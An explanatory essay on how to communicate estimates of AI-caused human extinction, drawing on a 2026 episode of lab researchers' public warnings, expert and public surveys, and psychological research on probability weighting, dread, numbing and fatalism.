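# Communicating the Risk of Human Extinction Without Causing Fatalism or Fanaticism

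## The estimates and the three ways of misreading them

An extinction estimate is a stated probability that humanity will die out by a given date or from a given cause. Scientists and philosophers have long offered such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. More recently, people who build artificial intelligence have offered them for their own technology, under the name p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term is loose and often includes futures where humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs. These estimates are hard to communicate to the public because listeners may dismiss them, conclude that nobody can do anything about the risk, or conclude that the stakes justify any action.

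### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that senior staff tend to worry more than junior ones. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes all three.

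As the story spread, some reports left out qualifications. Hubinger had also written that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams quoted and Axios did not. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) left out the same sentence and cut Marks's parenthesis, so his remark, as quoted, covered only extinction.

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within the week. Earlier warnings drew far fewer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes the difference to timing, because Americans had just turned against data centres. He also suggests there may have been an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term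 for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

Some senior researchers backed the figure. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI risk, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Others rejected it. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies'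 stock market debuts, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had an answer to that charge. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Politicians reacted within days and across party lines. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, wanted Anthropic's public offering halted until someone had investigated the claims. Gaydio reported that the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty.

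Much of the shock came from AI labs and the public understanding the number differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for "we are deeply unsure about something unprecedented". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares what everyone else heard to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

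### Who gave which number, for what event

Hubinger's figure was neither new nor unusually high for his field. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has repeatedly polled people who publish at the main AI conferences. Nolan gives the typical answers from 2022, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the full spread from 2023. Kauk also cites a forecasting tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of an audience at Harvard, and the think tank Rethink Priorities has polled the American public.

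| Who answered | Event in the question | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe outcome from AI | Median 5%; 10% when the question named loss of control | Nolan |
| Superforecasters and specialists, published 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | The two groups differ about tenfold | Kauk |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% | Kauk |
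| US public, 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median about 15%; commonest answer about 1% | Rethink Priorities |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%; range 5% to 95% | The meeting's organisers |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | As in 2023, with the word "unimpeded" added | Median in the 40–60% band | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
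| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% | Axios |

Only some of these estimates are small. In the tournament, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun's figure, below 0.01%, is small. But 5% is one in twenty, and the researchers' mean of 16.2% is about the risk in one round of Russian roulette. What psychologists know about how people respond to one-in-a-million hazards may not apply to a risk that large.

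Selection explains part of the spread in the estimates. People who lead AI safety organisations mostly chose that work because they already thought the danger serious, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a representative sample. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Opinion among researchers does not divide neatly into two camps, though. In the survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, which limits how far the percentages generalise.

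Question wording also explains some of the variation. In 2022, the median estimate was 10% for extinction through losing control of AI but 5% for extinction from AI by any route. Losing control is only one of those routes, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the question, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that seemingly unimportant framing choices change the answers, which is why it keeps every framing in each survey.

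The estimates also refer to different events. The researchers' 5% covers death and disempowerment together and doesn't show how much belongs to each. One of the safety leaders who answered in February 2026 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought need not make the future bad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regularly appears in p(doom) lists at 10–25%, for instance in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him giving that probability to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could leave billions of people alive. Coxon called the word doom "kind of silly" and talked about extinction.

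People who ask a chatbot will get a more settled answer than the evidence warrants. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question from 2023. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks their answers largely reflect what people have written, including published expert polls, and so may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

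### What the public thinks

In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Three years later, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* put concern at 61% among liberals, up from 42%, and at 44% among conservatives, little changed from 45%. After Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll which found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity.

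A respondent can be "concerned" without treating the issue as a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from before the episode (May and June 2026), in which 27% called extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Answers also depend on whether the poll suggests AI as a cause. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,450 British adults to list, unaided, three likely causes of human extinction. An estimated 9% named AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. A year earlier, YouGov included AI in a list of options, and 17% chose it.

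### What kind of number this is

No past extinctions by AI exist from which to calculate a frequency, so an extinction estimate is a degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. Someone who says 10% would be as surprised by extinction as by drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Two people can look at the same evidence and honestly hold different degrees of belief. Hinton has also given a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him as saying that such figures "are all just gut feelings". In an interview that Fortune covered, he would say only that the chance of AI takeover is above 1% and below 99%.

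Listeners seldom hear such an estimate as a personal judgment. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from Anthropic's alignment lead sounds like an expert measurement, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. Critics question whether anyone should publish these estimates.

A second distinction does more to decide whether people go wrong. A conditional estimate holds only if something is assumed. An all-things-considered estimate already allows for what people are likely to do. Suppose an analyst puts extinction at 20% if nobody slows AI development and at 4% if governments do slow it, and thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody will. Her all-things-considered estimate is

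0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6%.

If a campaign raises the chance of a slowdown from 40% to 60%, her estimate falls from 13.6% to 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4%. A second analyst believes that slowing down would change nothing, so his estimate is 13.6% with or without the campaign. Anyone who hears only "13.6%" cannot tell which analyst gave it, and so cannot tell whether acting is worthwhile.

Published estimates include both conditional and unconditional ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two from September 2026. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. The word "unimpeded" in the question put to the Harvard audience pushes answers towards the conditional kind, which is one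 of several reasons why the audience's median is so far above the researchers'. Conditions are also easily dropped when a claim is quoted. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence if it builds such a system without better alignment, and that if this happens "most people could die". Semafor quoted "most people could die" without either condition.

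### Dismissal, fatalism, fanaticism

Dismissal means treating an estimate as if it were zero, or as if it called for no response, without weighing the reasons behind it. Someone can disagree and give a low estimate without being dismissive. Klainerman, a mathematician, does so because, he argues, present systems improve against objectives that people set for them and have shown nothing like self-sustaining growth in general intelligence. The 25% of voters in The Argument's poll who call extinction likely but leave AI off their list of priorities are harder to classify. Some may never have taken their own answer seriously, while others may have done so but see nothing that a vote could change.

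That second attitude is fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A fatalist gives the same conditional estimate for every course of action, as the second analyst in the example does. Pessimism is a high estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% without a slowdown and 60% with one is very pessimistic but not a fatalist, because their estimate depends on what people do. Fatalism can also be cheerful, as in "it will all work out whatever we do". Despair is an emotion, the loss of hope, and people can feel it with or without being fatalists. Two readers who commented on an angry essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, show the difference. One thought there was "no way out of this one". The other felt powerless but went on to ask how individuals could mobilise.

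Coxon addressed fatalism when he wrote to his former colleagues, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. A fatalist who cites him, or Williams's 70%, repeats the number but omits the claim that came with it.

Writers on this subject often confuse two meanings of fanaticism. One is a willingness to break ordinary moral and legal limits for a cause. The 2026 attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this kind of fanaticism a more pressing worry. The other, from decision theory, is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a hundred billion billion future lives saves a hundred billion on average, so a fanatic in this sense prefers it to saving a million people for sure.

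Neither kind of fanaticism implies the other. A philosopher may accept the decision-theoretic view and never break a law, and a person may turn to violence because of a 90% estimate, without relying on tiny probabilities. Concern about AI does not depend on the decision-theoretic view. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, the ordinary prudence that leads people to insure their houses justifies a good deal of effort. Someone who accepts LeCun's figure and still wants to put the problem ahead of everything else comes much closer to needing the decision-theoretic view.

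Whether a warned person acts depends heavily on efficacy, the belief that action works. Psychologists distinguish three kinds. Self-efficacy is the belief that I can do something, such as write to a legislator or turn down a job. Response efficacy is the belief that doing it helps, for example that legislators heed letters or that laboratories notice refusals. Collective efficacy is the belief that we can succeed together, for example that rival governments could agree to slow down and keep to the agreement. Someone who signs every petition but expects nothing from any of them has roughly the first kind without the other two.

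Coxon's post had a specific request for a few thousand laboratory employees but offered far less to the millions of others who read it. Fortune (2026) asked "So what do we do about it?" two days later.

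## How people perceive small chances of enormous loss

Few people respond to a probability in proportion to its size. Some hear "10%" and take it to mean "probably won't happen", while others picture the disaster and ignore the number. Psychologists and economists have studied both reactions since the 1970s, mostly with gambles, insurance, pollution and electric shocks. They have only recently begun to ask about human extinction.

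### How people weight a probability

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and a range of sure losses. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble loses $4 on average. A 99% chance of losing $400 seemed only as bad as a sure loss of $380, although the average loss is $396.

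They summarised the pattern in a weighting function. It turns a stated probability p into a decision weight, meaning the influence that the probability has on the choice. For losses it is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The median student's exponent is 0.69, and an exponent of 1 would leave p unchanged. For a 10% chance, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. Their sum is 1.134, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives 0.170, so a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 17%.

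| Stated chance of loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77.5% | 0.9 |

On this curve, people exaggerate every extinction estimate in the range that AI researchers usually give, and they exaggerate LeCun's 0.01% proportionally far more than Hubinger's 10%. In the earlier example, a campaign cut an analyst's estimate from 13.6% to 10.4%, which lowers the decision weight by 3 points, from 20.4% to 17.4%. If the starting risk had been 3.2% and the campaign had eliminated it, the same 3.2-point reduction would have lowered the weight by 8.4 points. People therefore value eliminating a danger more than reducing a larger one by the same amount, but nobody working on AI can honestly promise to eliminate the risk of extinction.

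When the chance of losing was 50% or more, the students preferred the gamble to a sure loss of the same average size in 87% of their choices. Someone who thinks extinction nearly certain might likewise prefer a long shot to patient work with modest results, though this is a large extrapolation from choices about a few hundred dollars.

There are good reasons not to apply the curve to extinction unchanged. It comes from 25 students and stakes of at most $400, and Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The students also knew the exact odds, whereas an extinction estimate is somebody's degree of belief. This difference affects people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman cite Daniel Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. Finally, each student could name a sum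 of money that felt as bad as the gamble. Nobody can do that for extinction, so even if we had the correct probability weight, we would have no definite value to multiply it by.

### Rounding to zero

Near zero the curve may fail altogether. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

Insurance choices show that people can neglect small chances of large losses. In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed homeowners in parts of the United States prone to floods and earthquakes. Many were uninsured, even though the federal government subsidised flood insurance so heavily that it was a bargain for anyone who disliked risk. People who overweighted small chances of loss would have bought it. Many seem to have treated the disaster as too unlikely to think about.

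In a laboratory study published in 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had volunteers bid for insurance against a small chance of losing money. Some bid nothing, while others bid several times the average loss, so a typical bid calculated for the whole group would describe almost nobody in it. A typical reaction to p(doom) may hide the same kind of disagreement.

People move from one group to the other as they remember or forget disasters. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that many more households buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and that the number declines as the memory fades. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so memory cannot correct how people see the risk from AI in this way. Coxon's resignation may have been a weak substitute for such a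 memory. If so, we might expect the concern it raised to fade too.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that people split because they take "awful" as a reason for precautions and "unlikely" as a reason not to worry, and most cannot keep both in mind. They settle on one and play down the other. Their choice depends mainly on how upsetting the situation is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do. Citing research by Daniel Kahneman and others, he adds that people overreact to unlikely catastrophes but treat extremely unlikely ones as impossible. His explanation of the split is a practitioner's judgment, but it fits the insurance bids well.

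Sandman was commenting on a claim by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than on the road. The Atlantic built an article on the claim, which relied on a 0.1% annual chance of extinction that a British government review of climate economics had merely assumed for a calculation. Both publishers issued corrections. Sandman suspects that a sound figure would have been little more persuasive, because many readers would have reasoned that a catastrophe bigger than any they had heard of must be very unlikely.

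How large a risk seems also depends on the period the number covers. A risk of 0.1% a year sounds negligible but adds up to 9.5% over a century. A 5% chance of extinction between now and 2100 is about 0.07% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is small enough for a homeowner to ignore. Sunstein notes more generally that people may treat a risk as nonexistent even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is "far from trivial".

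### Probability neglect

Frightened people tend to make the opposite mistake. When a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, they focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this "probability neglect". He built on *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), which argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own reasoned assessment of it.

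The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, a ratio of about 1.4. Other participants imagined a $20 penalty instead of the shock, and they would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function alone predicts a ratio of about 24, which is fairly close to the result for the penalty but far from the result for the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the shape of the weighting curve depends on how much feeling an outcome arouses.

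In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the students read a plain description, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Median $100, mean $241 (20 students) | Median $100, mean $250 (13 students) |
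| 1 in 1,000,000 | Median $25, mean $59 (19 students) | Median $200, mean $211 (15 students) |

Students who read the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. Students who read the gruesome description would pay no more to remove the larger risk, and their median was lower for it than for the smaller one. That lower median makes no sense as a preference and probably reflects chance, since there were only 67 students across four groups. In an earlier run at the University of Chicago, students who read the plain description gave medians of $100 for the larger risk and $25 for the smaller one, while those who read the gruesome description gave a median of $100 for both.

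Part of this literature has failed to replicate. In another experiment from the same paper as the shock experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. With a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they were certain to get it. A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% at certainty. Because a kiss is a pleasant outcome, this failure is not direct evidence against the shock result, but it is a reason for caution about a finding from small samples.

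Some studies have stronger designs. Makani et al. (2024) describe one by Thorsten Pachur and colleagues, who asked Swiss students what they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as memory loss or diarrhoea. The researchers then used each student's answers to build matching choices about money, so that the two sets had the same monetary value but differed in emotion. Makani et al. list this among several studies in which people made worse decisions about the emotional outcomes. So the effect probably exists, though its size is uncertain. Sunstein himself says that large differences in probability often still matter to people, but less than standard theory predicts, and that people pay more attention to probability once they can see what a precaution costs.

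If probability neglect applies to extinction, a frightened audience will hardly distinguish a 1% estimate from a 10% estimate. That might help someone who wants to alarm people, but the same audience will also ignore a drop from 13.6% to 10.4%, which is the kind of progress that policy can make. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write in a footnote that when a dreaded outcome is likely, people may undervalue a real reduction in the risk because they think the outcome will happen anyway.

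Reassurance doesn't reliably help either, because talking about a harm makes it easier to picture. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite research in which discussing a low-probability risk made people more worried, even when most of the discussion consisted of trustworthy assurances that the danger was tiny.

### Dread

Some hazards frighten people more than others that kill just as many. Sandman compares Hazard A, which kills 50 scattered, anonymous people every year, with Hazard B, which has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but he expects the public to tolerate A and refuse B.

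The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how new, controllable or deadly each one was. The scales whose ratings rose and fell together formed two groups, which Slovic described in a 1987 article in Science. The first, dread, combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Efendic (2021) also describes dread as a major determinant of perceived risk in the early studies.

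AI is hard to place on this map because people may have different things in mind when they rate it. Extinction by an uncontrollable superintelligence has almost every feature that goes with dread and unfamiliarity, while a chatbot that someone chooses to use every morning has hardly any. Efendic also describes the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling, so that learning about a technology's benefits makes its risks seem smaller. People who find AI useful may therefore judge it safer for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. This is an inference from Slovic's scales, not a measurement of AI on them, but the polls are consistent with it. Few British adults named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, whereas most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned when asked about AI directly. The two polls differ in country, year and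 wording, so the gap is only suggestive.

The standard example of dread leading people into greater danger is the rise in road deaths after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many Americans stopped flying and some of them drove instead, although driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years, and in 2004 he estimated that there had been about 350 extra deaths. In 2006 he extended the period to twelve months and estimated roughly 1,500, about six times the 246 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

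Gigerenzer's method shows that more people died than the trend would suggest, but it can't show why. In 2009 the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a statistical model to adjust for other influences on road deaths and found an even larger effect of 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. The same year Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the explanation. They found the increase in the Northeast, near the attacks, along with more drivers cited for alcohol or drugs, which points to stress more than to a switch from planes to cars. In 2012 Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied with a comparison of states, which showed that deaths rose most where driving rose most. Nearness to New York explained part of the extra driving, but highway miles and registered cars per inhabitant explained more.

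The extra driving therefore seems real, and fear was probably one cause among several. Longer queues at airport security also made flying less attractive, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that such precautions may push people into cars. In any case, the episode transfers poorly to AI, because people frightened of extinction have no private alternative like the one travellers had in 2001, when they could drive instead of fly.

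### Numbness to scale

A person who cares a great deal about one death does not care a million times as much about a million deaths. Slovic and others call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in a bright one. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people thought aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. They were responding to the proportion of the camp that would be saved.

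Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, come closest to testing numbness with extinction itself. Their respondents did not round this risk to zero when asked for a number. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause at 5% over the next hundred years, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15% this century. But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, the medians were 30% and 40%.

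An experiment with 1,000 Americans tried to make the scale of extinction vivid. Half of them first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Then everyone answered the same question about the whole human population. The median answer for the world was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest. That difference is large but far from proportional to the number of deaths. The world has roughly 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if only the number of deaths counted, someone who said 10% for the city should say about one in 80,000 for the world.

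It also had no detectable effect on people's priorities. Both groups said how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and ordinary concerns such as healthcare and education, on a scale from −3 to +3, and their averages of 0.54 and 0.64 were too close to tell apart. In another experiment, with 568 people, a 10–15 minute course in expected value, which means multiplying each outcome's probability by how good or bad it is, had no effect on priorities either. The course did lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 12% among people who had not taken it and 5% among those who had, so the training left more people thinking that extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

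The form of the question mattered much more than any of this teaching. When one American sample was asked about extinction alone, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample compared it with seven other issues and ranked it sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The Argument's poll of voters found the same gap for AI.

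Numbness is only one explanation for these answers. Someone might rank poverty higher because people are suffering from it now, or because its remedies are better understood, and Coleman and colleagues say they did not examine such preferences closely. Fatalism does not look like the main reason, since 92.4% of one sample believed humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when another sample rated who could reduce it meaningfully, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments averaged 5.78 and typical individual citizens 3.04.

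### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% made a much bigger difference than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. He predicted that most people would disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They changed the middle outcome to a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible, and dropped the mention of nuclear war. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best of the three outcomes and extinction as the worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and extinction. The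 researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Some groups answered a changed version of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population and go on to a long future. In a fourth, they were told that survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way".

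| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages are the shares of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Every change raised the share, although the American result for sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. Among 28 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad with the plain wording alone.

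Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the immediate victims and overlook the lost future. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Schubert (2019) adds that lay views on the question may be unstable, since a mere reminder changes so many people's answers. That seems right, but it does not show that the answers people give after the reminder are correct. The reminder directs attention to the consideration that favours Parfit's view, and someone who thinks that killing billions is already about as bad as anything can be has not made a mistake.

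Experts carefully distinguish extinction from catastrophes that leave survivors, but most listeners see little difference. Warnings about AI such as Amodei's "really quite catastrophically wrong" and Coxon's "kill us all" may therefore affect them in much the same way. Speakers can quickly lead people to see extinction as a separate category by describing the splendid future at stake. But arguments that almost any sacrifice is justified to protect that future start from the same description, so it carries a risk that a plain warning about people alive today does not.

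### Dividing money among several disasters

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked whether people who do accept the probabilities would spend a budget sensibly. Humanity survives only if it survives every existential risk, so its overall chance of survival is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each one, which makes it harder to see how best to divide the budget.

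Suppose one disaster has a 50% chance of happening and another has 10%, and that spending the whole budget on either one would cut its chance by 8 percentage points. With no spending, the chance of surviving both is 0.50 × 0.90, or 45%. Spending everything on the less likely disaster raises it to 0.50 × 0.98, or 49%. An even split raises it to 0.54 × 0.94, or 50.8%. Spending everything on the likelier disaster raises it the most, to 0.58 × 0.90, or 52.2%, because adding 8 points to a 50% chance of survival is a larger proportional increase than adding them to a 90% chance.

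For each risk, the general rule divides the current chance of surviving it by how much the full budget would raise that chance. Money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio matches the next lowest, then to both together, and so on until the money runs out. In the example, the ratios are 6.25 and 11.25, and spending the whole budget on one risk adds only 1 to its ratio, so the more likely disaster gets everything.

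In the experiments, participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood, and they had to minimise the chance that any of the three happened. After Elga and colleagues excluded those who failed the checks, 2,072 Americans remained across all versions, and each completed six problems.

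People spread the money too evenly across the disasters. On a scale where 0 means everything goes to one disaster and 1.10 means an equal three-way split, the best budgets averaged 0.83 and the participants' budgets averaged 1.03. Participants responded fairly well to how much good the money would do against each disaster, but much too weakly to how dangerous each disaster already was, so they underfunded the most likely ones.

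Rewording the problem did not help. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which nearly reveals the answer. Their budgets closely tracked those of the original group, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. Of the people who saw the multiplying factor, 59% failed the attention check, against about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues also report that average allocations did not differ between versions, but this is not evidence, unlike the correlations, because three shares of one budget always average a third.

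The task gives everyone agreed probabilities, whereas superforecasters and specialists differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk from AI. Someone who doubts the figures has a reason to spread the money around, but participants hedged even though the figures in the experiment were certain. The task also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues call unrealistic for most real problems. They suggest, but did not test, showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that nobody has to multiply the chances unaided.

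## Fatalism and learned helplessness

Elga and colleagues told their participants exactly how much each dollar would reduce each risk. People who hear a real extinction estimate have no such assurance, and some conclude that nothing they do will reduce the risk at all. There is an old philosophical argument for that conclusion, but it is a bad one. People also give up without any argument, a response psychologists have studied since the 1960s, at first in dogs.

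### The argument that effort is pointless

During the bombing of London in the Second World War, some people saw no reason to take shelter when the siren sounded. Either a bomb was going to kill them or it was not. If it was, no precaution would work, and if it was not, they did not need one. A bomb that was going to kill you had your number on it. The philosopher Michael Dummett, in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), set out this reasoning in order to find the mistake in it. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

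1. Either AI will destroy humanity or it will not.
2. If it will, any effort to prevent this will fail.
3. If it will not, any effort to prevent it is unnecessary.
4. So there is no point in making an effort.

The Lazy Argument is an ancient version of fatalism in which a sick man sees no point in calling a doctor because he will either recover or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* describes the reply of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. He thought that some things happen whatever anyone does, such as the eventual death of every mortal, but that others come about only through particular causes. If the man is going to recover because a doctor treats him, the treatment and the recovery are "co-fated", and he would not recover without the treatment.

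Chrysippus believed that earlier causes determine every event, so his reply should satisfy even someone who thinks the future of AI is already settled. An outcome can follow inevitably from its causes and still depend on what people do, because their actions are among those causes.

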